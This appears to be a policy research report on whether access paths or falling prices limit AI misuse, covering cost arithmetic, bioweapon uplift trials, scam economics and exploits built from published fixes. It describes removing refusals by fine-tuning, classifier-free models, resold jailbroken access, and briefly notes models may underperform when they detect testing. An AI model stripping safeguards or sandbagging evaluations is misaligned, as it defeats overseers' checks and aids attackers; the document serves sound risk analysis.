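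An attacker who must keep up with an active defender may therefore face the rising costs that Ord describes, while one who needs only a fixed capability can wait for its price to fall.

### How long an attacker would have to wait

Suppose that a task needs $100,000 of inference and the attacker has $1,000. If the price falls r-fold each year, the waiting time in years is

t = ln(100,000 / 1,000) / ln(r) = 4.61 / ln(r)

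| Assumption | Yearly fall | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman's average | 13-fold | 22 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10-fold | 24 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5-fold | 34 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3-fold | 50 months |
| Zhu's hedonic index | 0.51 in logs | 9 years |
| Cheaper hardware only | 1.43-fold | 13 years |

The nine-year figure would apply to an attacker whose costs followed the market as a whole, but few attackers' costs would. Two to three years is a more reasonable estimate for an attacker who switches to the cheapest adequate model, if the benchmark trends hold for the attacker's task. An attacker who never changes models and gains only from cheaper chips would wait roughly thirteen years.

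How fast the price falls also depends on the capability's age. If the yearly rate starts at 75-fold and slows steadily to 4.7-fold over two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, the price of a new capability would fall 100-fold in about 16 months. For a capability that is already two years old, the same fall would take three years at a constant 4.7-fold a year.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, raising an attacker's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 would shorten the wait until they could afford a capability by only about three months, and raising it to $10,000 would shorten the wait by about 11 months. A single price cut can have a similar effect. OpenAI's 80 per cent cut for GPT-5.6 Luna was equivalent to about seven and a half months of average price decline for anyone who could use that model.

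The calculation covers inference alone, so the attacker would also need money for any labour or equipment.

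## Separating the two effects in the data

The two kinds of diffusion often occur together. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, and sold access to it at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares these prices with the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for o1-preview, an early version of the closed model that R1 roughly matched in mathematics and science. Because R1 opened a new access path and its tokens also cost about 1/27 as much, a count of its users could not show whether the access path or the price attracted them.

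Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was closer to a pure case of access-path diffusion. Running a general set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29 per cent. Investors seem to have noticed the difference from R1. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 per cent after R1's release but under 5 per cent after Kimi K3's, when shares in rival Chinese developers fell most. Taboga thinks R1 gave investors new information about the cost of AI, while Kimi K3 only added another supplier at the existing price, but doesn't treat this as proof because other news moved the same shares on those days.

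### How one change causes the other

Even when the two changes happen months apart, one may have caused the other. Competition from open-weight models can push down the prices of closed ones. Gundlach and colleagues give this as the reason prices fell faster across all models than among open-weight models alone. In mathematics, prices fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold among open-weight models. The 90 per cent intervals overlap, however, so the real difference, and the effect of competition, may be much smaller.

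In an earlier post, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noticed irregular price falls around May 2024 and suggested that cheap open models had forced down the prices of later closed ones. Competition among closed developers could have the same effect.

A price cut on a closed service counts as price-driven diffusion, even if the developer made it because a rival had published weights. If the rival had kept its weights private, there might have been no new access path and no price cut.

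Falling costs can also create access paths, because cheaper training lets more companies build rival models. According to Taboga, R1's reinforcement learning used only about $294,000 of computing power on top of the cost of its base model, though some analysts doubt DeepSeek's figures.

A popular release can also strain the supply of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of Kimi K3's release because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) raised its fees three times in 2026, as demand for computing exceeded supply across the industry.

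### The cost figures in AISI's study

AISI's July 2026 study, which estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, also compared costs. For each pair of models, AISI used the tasks that both solved every time. The last column below shows the fall in cost expected from Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly trend, which is a factor of 13^(m/12) after m months.

| Models compared | Cost per task | Months apart | Actual fall | Predicted fall |
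|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | 4 | 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | 5 | 45-fold | 2.9-fold |

GLM-5.2 cost almost exactly what the trend predicts, while V4-Pro cost about a fifteenth of the predicted amount. At the rate V4-Pro implies, costs would fall 9,000-fold in a year, so something besides the usual trend must have contributed.

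Crediting the whole trend to price-driven diffusion, and only what exceeds it to the open-weight release, would leave out some of the release's effect. The trend follows the cheapest way to reach each score, and open-weight models are often the cheapest. On a science test in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up much of the low- and mid-priced part of the frontier, meaning the models that no other model beat on both price and score.

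The trend also comes from data on mathematics, science and games, and it averages capabilities of different ages. Roodman and Bye report that prices for new capabilities fall 75-fold a year. At that rate, prices would fall about fourfold in four months, and GLM-5.2 would look expensive.

The results differ again in AISI's longer exercises. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5 at $46 per run rather than $85. That is a 1.8-fold fall in cost over almost seven months, whereas the trend predicts about 4.5-fold.

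### The discount behind the 45-fold fall

Part of V4-Pro's low cost came from a price cut that DeepSeek made after publishing the weights. Willison (2026) dates the release to 24 April. CAISI lists the launch prices per million tokens as $3.48 for output, $1.74 for new input and $0.0145 for cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier step. In May DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*.

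AISI's figures must include the discount. AISI puts the cost of V4-Pro's 100-million-token network run at $1.19, but at launch prices the run would have cost at least $1.45, even if every token had been cached. Without the discount, V4-Pro would have cost about $1.12 per narrow task, or one-eleventh as much as Opus 4.5.

DeepSeek then raised its prices in mid-August, some by as much as 1,100 per cent, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* shows that cached input at peak hours now costs about 12 times its discounted price, while new input off-peak costs only 1.5 times its discounted price. How much more a task costs therefore depends on its mix of tokens and the time of day.

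| DeepSeek's prices | V4-Pro, cost per task | Times cheaper than Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch in April | $1.12 | 11 |
| With the discount, as in AISI's study | $0.28 | 45 |
| After the August rise | $0.42 to $3.40 | 4 to 30 |

The first and last rows assume that the model uses the same number of tokens as in AISI's tests. Anyone could download the weights throughout this period, so the differences between the rows are due to price alone. Jiang (2026) says in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that the May discount triggered a price war. DeepSeek could reverse the discount, but it could not recall the weights it had released.

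### The cheapest closed model of the same date

The right baseline for judging what V4-Pro's release did to prices is the cheapest adequate closed model on sale at the same time, not Opus 4.5. By April 2026 a customer might have found a closed model that was good enough and much cheaper than Opus 4.5, and the open-weight release would not have caused that saving.

CAISI made such a comparison between V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well on public tests and didn't cost much more per token. Both scored 32 per cent on CAISI's set of difficult security exercises, although CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score from a sample. At launch prices, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53 per cent less expensive to 41 per cent more expensive.

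These figures allow a rough breakdown of the 45-fold fall, assuming that GPT-5.4 mini could do AISI's narrow tasks and that CAISI's cost ratios applied to them. If V4-Pro cost $1.12 per task at launch, GPT-5.4 mini would have cost between $0.79 and $2.38.

| Step | Fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.4 mini | 5- to 16-fold |
| GPT-5.4 mini to V4-Pro at launch | 0.7- to 2.1-fold |
| DeepSeek's discount | 4-fold |

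A value below 1 means that V4-Pro cost more. The three steps multiply to 45 when the low end of one range is paired with the high end of the other. On these assumptions, V4-Pro's release changed the price very little for someone who could already use GPT-5.4 mini. It mattered mainly to people who couldn't, or who didn't want OpenAI to see their requests. But GPT-5.4 mini may well be worse than Opus 4.5 at AISI's tasks, in which case the release accounts for more of the price change.

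GLM-5.2 had a cheap closed competitor too. In Taboga's figures, the general set of tests cost $712 to run with GLM-5.2 and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5. An ordinary customer who needed only that level of general performance would have saved nothing by choosing the open-weight model. The cost comparison might differ for cyber tasks.

### Advertised prices and private hosting

AISI calculated its costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other providers and notes that real costs may vary. The choice of provider can change the cost substantially. For the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at the discounted price, Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek at $0.18 per million tokens and the next cheapest host at $0.59. The gap was much smaller for the August version. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists DeepSeek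 at $1.77 per task and the next cheapest hosts at $1.85 and $1.86.

DeepSeek's discounted price was a poor guide to what it cost others to run the weights, because DeepSeek may have been running the model more efficiently than anyone else or selling it at a loss. The prices of independent hosts are a better guide, but slower service could cost less, because many hosts, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, set their prices with fast answers in mind.

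An attacker who wants privacy can't use any of these hosts without some risk. V4-Pro's files take up 865 gigabytes, according to Willison, so running it takes at least seven of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips. With invented figures of $20 an hour for eight rented chips and ten hours for a run, an attacker would pay $200, more than twice AISI's $85 for Opus 4.5. A host can charge much less because its chips serve many customers at once, while the attacker pays for chips that are idle much of the time. Running many attacks in parallel would lower the cost of each.

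An open-weight release may lower the price for people willing to use a host and raise it for people who insist on privacy.

### Dividing the credit

Better price data would not fully separate the two effects, because some people can act only after both access and price change. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a capability. Forty have accounts with the closed service, and the developer has banned the other sixty. In each group, a quarter can afford $15 per task and three-quarters can afford $6.

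| Situation | People who can act |
|---|---|
| Closed service only, at $15 | 10 |
| Open-weight model also available, both at $15 | 25 |
| Closed service only, at $6 | 30 |
| Open-weight model also available, both at $6 | 75 |

Together the two changes add 65 people. If we count the new path first, it adds 15 and the price fall adds the remaining 50. If we count the price fall first, it adds 20 and the path adds 45. The path's share of the increase is therefore 23 per cent or 69 per cent, depending only on which change we count first.

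The usual solution is to average each change's effect over the possible orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It credits the path with (15 + 45)/2 = 30 people and the price fall with (50 + 20)/2 = 35, which add up to 65. Thirty of the 65 needed both changes, and the average credits half of them to each. With a third change, such as weaker safeguards, there would be six orders to average.

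The dates of the events aren't enough to separate the two effects. Counting in date order attributes everyone who needed both changes to whichever change came last. V4-Pro's weights came out before the discount became permanent, so this method would attribute those people to the discount, even though they would have gained nothing from the discount without the weights.

The average divides credit fairly between the two changes, but it is a poor guide to policy. Once the price has fallen, keeping the path closed would stop 45 people, rather than the average of 30. Once the path is open, keeping the price at $15 would stop 50. These figures add up to 95, but both include the 30 people who needed both changes, so the sum overstates what the two policies would achieve together.

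### Data that would separate them better

Taboga gives estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of its tokens in the week of R1's release and 62 per cent a year later, even though R1 was both open and cheap. Their share was down to 23 per cent in July 2026, but their volume still grew almost 40-fold, so use of other models mostly added to use of the closed ones rather than replacing it.

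Price only partly explains which models people use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's records, found a weak overall correlation between a model's price and its use. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace shift with their relative prices and capabilities.

A more useful count would separate new users who are existing customers saving money from those whom closed developers had banned or don't serve. Marketplace records don't include people who run a model on their own hardware, which attackers are more likely than most to do.

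**Closed-model prices before and after a release.** Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose price had changed after launch, so a study would need to follow the cheapest closed model at each level of capability. It could compare a level that an open-weight model has just reached with a slightly higher level that none has reached. If the closed price fell by 60 per cent at the lower level and 30 per cent at the higher one, competition from the open model might explain the difference. This method would miss some of the effect if developers cut their prices before an expected release. A single case is even harder to interpret. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna two weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

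**Prices of illicit access.** Suppose a criminal seller charges $40 for a session with a closed model whose safeguards no longer work, and the session uses $10 of tokens at the normal price. The extra $30 is a rough measure of what buyers will pay to avoid the access barrier. If the seller's price dropped to $15 after an open-weight release while token prices stayed the same, the barrier would have fallen. If token prices halved instead and the seller charged $35, the markup would still be $30 and the barrier would be unchanged. Real prices would be harder to interpret, because a thief who sells stolen accounts doesn't pay for the tokens and may charge less than the developer.

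## Biological and chemical weapons: does access or price limit attackers?

Biological and chemical attacks are rare but could kill many people. The usual view is that access to a capable model, not price, limits these attackers. This view rests on four premises. First, an attacker needs only a few runs of a model, so inference is a tiny share of the cost. Second, closed models block the most dangerous help. Third, a path without safeguards, such as a downloaded model, removes that block. Fourth, AI makes a real difference to whether an attack succeeds. The evidence is weakest for the fourth premise.

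### How much inference a project needs

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. About half of them could use leading AI models. The most tokens any participant used was 1.4 million, which would cost at most $35 at Claude Opus 4.6 prices.

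Inference costing $35 would be a very small expense even for a poor attacker. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked volunteers to plan attacks for an imaginary lone attacker with $7,500. The $35 would be less than half a per cent of that budget, and a tenfold price fall would save about $32.

Using more inference may not help much either. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the estimate is imprecise. This was the only task with enough successes to analyse.

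The first premise therefore holds for someone who asks a hosted model for advice, but it is less certain for someone who runs a large model privately or sets agents to work on long tasks.

### What closed models block

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In one test, SecureBio asked for help getting DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused, but an early version with its classifiers switched off rarely did. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The classifiers had apparently done most of the blocking in the early version, and anyone who stole its weights would not have had the classifiers.

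Closed models blocked much less in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Of those who could use AI, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The problems tested knowledge and skills that could be misused, but the participants were not openly asking for a weapon. Developers can't block all such questions without also turning away students and researchers.

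The second premise is therefore strongest for explicit requests to today's best-guarded models. Much of the background knowledge is available from closed models anyway.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), they assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

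Researchers gave the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, two kinds of extra training. The first cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities, which supports the third premise. The second aimed to make the model as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser.

The researchers then ran four biology tests of their own, on practical laboratory knowledge, faults in procedures and the stages of a biological attack. They ran four more with SecureBio.

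- **Compared with o3.** The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about level on SecureBio's tests.
- **Compared with open-weight models.** The modified model was generally the best. On SecureBio's tests it averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. But on most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.
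- **Compared with human experts.** It was still worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

The researchers also tried spending more on inference by having the model answer each question many times and choosing the most common answer. This did not improve its biology scores.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. It had already placed o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

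OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that more data and better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. But they did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

The study also covered cybersecurity, where the extra training made little difference. The modified model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level security puzzles, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Repeated attempts can help with these puzzles because an attacker can see when one has worked. Biological advice is much harder to check without trying it in a laboratory.

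### Open-weight models since August 2025

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and the company's own Beam, on newer versions of SecureBio's tests. The expert scores come from biologists who answered some or all of the same questions.

| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
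| Virology, text questions only | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, scored between 48 and 61 per cent on the pathogen test, so no newer open-weight model among them can have beaten gpt-oss-120b by more than 13 points. On the molecular biology test, the largest possible gain is 16 points. Open-weight models have therefore improved at this kind of question since August 2025, but gpt-oss-120b already answered many of these questions correctly.

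Open models may no longer be far behind closed models on virology questions. Anterola and colleagues report a score of about 52 per cent for leading models on a version of the virology test, although the two versions may not be directly comparable.

The newer models are also good at using tools. In a DNA design exercise done entirely on a computer, three of the 13 models passed every attempt they completed. On a similar exercise in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 17 per cent without AI and 78 per cent with it. A person who can hand the whole exercise to a model needs less skill than someone who must do it themselves with a model's advice.

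OpenAI's comparison with o3 is now out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as "High" in biology, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal in overall ability to a model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Some open-weight models may therefore have reached the "High" level in biology, though overall ability is only a rough guide to biological skill.

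There is less evidence on chemical weapons. The 13 models scored between 59 and 78 per cent on a multiple-choice test of related chemistry, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The test leaves out the most sensitive material, and a model that can choose the right answer from four may not be able to guide a real project.

Reflection AI concluded that publishing Beam would add little biological or chemical risk because comparable models were already available. OpenAI had made a similar argument for gpt-oss. Each release makes the risk added by the next one look smaller, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

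Most of these models also have weak safeguards. Even without modification, ten of the 13 refused at most 36 per cent of high-risk biology requests.

### How much AI helps novices

A model can contain more knowledge than an expert has and still be of little use to a beginner. Four recent trials have measured how people perform with AI.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Over 17% correct with AI, about 5% with the internet only |
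| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% with the internet only |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 each for biology and chemistry | Planning an attack | No material improvement over the internet in either field |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Planning the laboratory production of a pathogen | Average score of 6.6 with Kimi K3, 0.4 with Beam |

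AI helped most on the computer problems. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose about 3.5-fold. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But on one virology task, the organisers gave everyone the most important published paper, and people with AI did no better than those without it. The researchers suspect that AI's advantage on such tasks comes largely from finding the right literature.

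In the laboratory, 4 of 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial shows roughly what a less guarded access path would have offered a novice in mid-2025. People with AI got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

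The planning trial by Amazon staff and the firm Nemesys Insights also covered radiological and nuclear attacks and had 527 participants in all. Most had some relevant education but no degree in the field. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was large, statistically significant, and present both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. For chemical attacks, AI improved some practical parts of the revised plans but not the science. The strict standard makes a false alarm unlikely, but it could miss a real improvement that appears only in new plans or only in revised ones.

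Reflection AI's trial provides the weakest evidence of how much AI helps, because everyone in it used AI. Nine of ten people with Beam and eight of ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but a trial of 20 people is too small to rule out large benefits for a few.

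Some smaller trials gave more cause for concern. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, with roughly eight to ten people, AI gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, and that the tests contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anterola and colleagues reviewed developers' own reports and call the evidence ambiguous and uneven across the stages of an attack. They add that a model may perform worse if it detects that it is being tested.

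### Materials and hands-on skill

The main objection to the access argument is that a model can't supply materials, equipment or practical skill. The laboratory trial supports this objection. About 94 per cent of participants failed to finish the core tasks, even though the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

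Part of the difficulty, however, was that the AI models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent mistakes, including the wrong choice of DNA fragments. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a new trial might show a larger benefit, though better advice would still not provide the materials or teach someone to handle them.

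Attackers may also have more training than the participants did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier already has laboratory skills and access to equipment, but might still need advice on an unfamiliar step. The trials of novices don't measure how much that advice would help such a person.

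Even a small increase in the chance of success could matter when an attack might kill thousands of people. If AI raised a project's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, the expected deaths from the same number of projects would rise by 40 per cent.

The objection weakens the claim that a new access path would lead to attacks, but it doesn't make price more important. As in the earlier example of a guarded capability, the cost of materials makes the savings from the new path and from the price fall a smaller share of the total cost, but the new path still saves far more.

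### Where price could matter

The $35 estimate assumes that a company hosts the model. An attacker who wants nobody to see the questions might rent chips instead. At the invented price of $20 an hour used earlier, running a large model for all 156 hours of the laboratory trial would cost $3,120, or 42 per cent of the imaginary attacker's $7,500. If the attacker saved the questions for one hour per session, the cost would fall to $780. Cheaper hardware, or a capable model that runs on a home computer, would substantially reduce this attacker's costs.

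Software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make the model more capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that it can also enable help that the model alone would refuse. Developers are testing such systems on longer laboratory tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms.

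Such work could use far more tokens than a conversation. If each run cost $85, as AISI's 100-million-token cyber runs did with Opus 4.6, the whole $7,500 would buy 88 runs. After a 13-fold price fall, it would buy over 1,100. The extra runs would help only if the project needed that many and the attacker could use the results.

Reflection AI had each model try ten DNA-screening tasks three times each. Beam averaged 28 per cent across all attempts, but 52 per cent when only its best attempt at each task counted. An attacker would have to recognise the best attempt without the graders' help. Cheap repetition is therefore likely to help a trained biologist more than a novice, who can't easily tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

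**Specialised design tools.** *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes growing concern about AI models that help design new proteins and organisms. A project that needed thousands of candidate designs would spend more on computing than one that needed only advice. But somebody would still have to make and test the candidates, which could easily cost more than generating them.

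Attackers may also have to pay for training. The attacker in the gpt-oss study needed at least $1 million of computing power to specialise the model. More groups could try this if the cost fell. If one group then shared its modified model, everyone else could use it without paying for the training, and the capability would spread through a new access path.

A small chance of success per person adds up if enough people try. If 1,000 independent projects each had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. But hosted inference costs $35 per project, which already excludes hardly anyone, so a lower price would add few people. Removing safeguards could add more, if the safeguards now stop people who have the intent and materials.

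### How a first attack might come about

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, works back from an imagined attack to the mistakes that could have contributed to it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examine the choices of AI developers, distributors and governments throughout a model's life. They describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions, covering cyber, biological and chemical terrorism.

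This approach suits a capability that spreads through new access paths, because someone usually decides to open them. A developer chooses whether to publish weights and how thoroughly to test them first, a distributor chooses whether to host a modified copy, and a government chooses what to require of both. Prices mostly fall through competition and better technology, so an attack is harder to trace to a decision that made inference cheaper.

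An investigation after a real attack could test the access argument. The argument would look stronger if the attacker had tried a closed model, been refused, and then got the same help from an unguarded one. It would look weaker if the attacker had used an ordinary closed account throughout, or had relied on years of laboratory training and used AI only for minor tasks.

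## Cyberattacks and fraud: does access or price limit attackers?

Price should matter more for cybercrime than for biological weapons, because criminals repeat the same attack many times and earn little from most targets. An attack that costs c dollars is worth making if

q × G > c

where q is the chance of success and G is the gain from a success. If one scam message in 100,000 earns $500, the average message earns half a cent. A fraudster who pays one cent per message loses money, while one who pays a tenth of a cent makes a profit. In a break-in, spending more tokens on repeated attempts can also raise q.

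The argument applies only when running the model is a large part of c and the attacker already has access to a good enough model. Inference is now a small part of the cost of most mass fraud, and attackers who want to break into well-defended companies often lack a good enough model.

### What a scam message costs

According to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many tests, later cost about a fifteenth as much. The table applies these prices, and DeepSeek's from early 2025, to scam messages of 200 tokens (about 150 words). It counts only output tokens and assumes each victim pays $500.

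| Price per million output tokens | Cost of a million messages | Victims needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| $120 (GPT-4, early 2023) | $24,000 | 48 |
| $8 (GPT-4.1) | $1,600 | 4 |
| $1.10 (DeepSeek V3, early 2025) | $220 | 1 |
| $0.11 (after another tenfold fall) | $22 | 1 |

In 2023, the price of inference could have deterred a fraudster. By early 2025, the money taken from one victim in a million was enough to cover it, and another tenfold fall in price would save the fraudster only $198.

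Fraudsters also have to pay to send the messages and to collect the money without getting caught. If that cost $2,000 per million messages, inference at DeepSeek's price would be about 10 per cent of the total. Having someone check each message would cost far more, $60,000 per million messages at Musser's estimate of about six cents per review.

The possible gains are much larger than any of these costs. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023. A billion 200-token messages would cost about $220,000 at DeepSeek's price, less than 0.01% of those losses.

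Propaganda is just as cheap to write. Ten million posts of the same length would cost about $2,200 with DeepSeek V3, compared with $240,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price. A small political group could afford $2,200, though it would still have to get people to read the posts.

### Small models on cheap hardware

Fraudsters don't have to pay by the token. Puri, a researcher at RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on cheap hardware. Puri estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes.

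Puri estimated scale from real campaigns, including automated propaganda about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. The study divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing power needed to generate them on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Simulations then varied the unknowns, such as model size and post length, to give a range for each campaign.

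For every campaign, one V100 or one M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, had enough capacity for much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper estimates, and Puri found they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

The study doesn't give a cost per message. As a rough estimate, if the chips cost $5,000 and the fraudster used them to write ten million messages, the hardware would cost 0.05 cents per message before electricity, about twice DeepSeek's price. A fraudster would therefore buy hardware mainly for privacy.

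Puri acknowledges that it is less certain whether such small models are good enough for these campaigns. In one experiment the study cites, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The evidence on phishing is less direct because it comes from a closed model, Claude 3.5, which wrote emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri notes that several small open-weight models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking.

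Small models are also improving quickly. Among more than 5,000 open-weight models, the size needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year, though part of the drop may come from tuning models to the tests.

### Long conversations

Price has mattered for longer in scams that depend on a conversation. Suppose a model and a victim each send 100 messages of 100 tokens, and the model rereads the whole conversation before every reply. It would process about a million input tokens and write 10,000. At the prices given earlier, this would cost $5.25 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V3.

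If one conversation in a hundred earned $200, the average conversation would earn $2. The fraudster would then lose an average of $3.25 per conversation using Opus 4.6 but make $1.72 using DeepSeek V3, as long as DeepSeek V3 was equally convincing. If DeepSeek V3's price fell tenfold, the profit would rise only to $1.97.

For most fraud, then, access to a model and its price are probably no longer the main limits. Anyone can download a model that writes plausible messages, and running it costs very little. The remaining effort and expense go into reaching people, winning their trust and getting their money.

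### Exploits made from published fixes

Breaking into computers takes a more capable model and many more tokens. One common kind of attack uses flaws that the software's developer has already fixed. The published fix can help an attacker identify the flaw, and anyone who hasn't yet installed the update is still vulnerable. Security researchers call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap.

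*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in Firefox. The model had only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an exploit that could read a file on a user's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

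The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or an average of about $17,000 for each of six versions. If they had continued for a year, with one new version a week at $1,000 each, the average would have fallen to about $2,800.

Future exploits may also cost more, because the exploits for the most recent versions relied on an additional flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

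The access barrier was very low. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the study, including its developer Z.ai, blocked or refused the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) had run similar tests at Anthropic in June, described in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They used 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows and gave each model three attempts per fix, with the model's safeguards off. They checked whether each model could crash the unpatched system by triggering the flaw that the fix addressed, and then whether it could use the flaw to take full control of the machine.

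| Model | Flaws triggered (of 21) | Exploits giving full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

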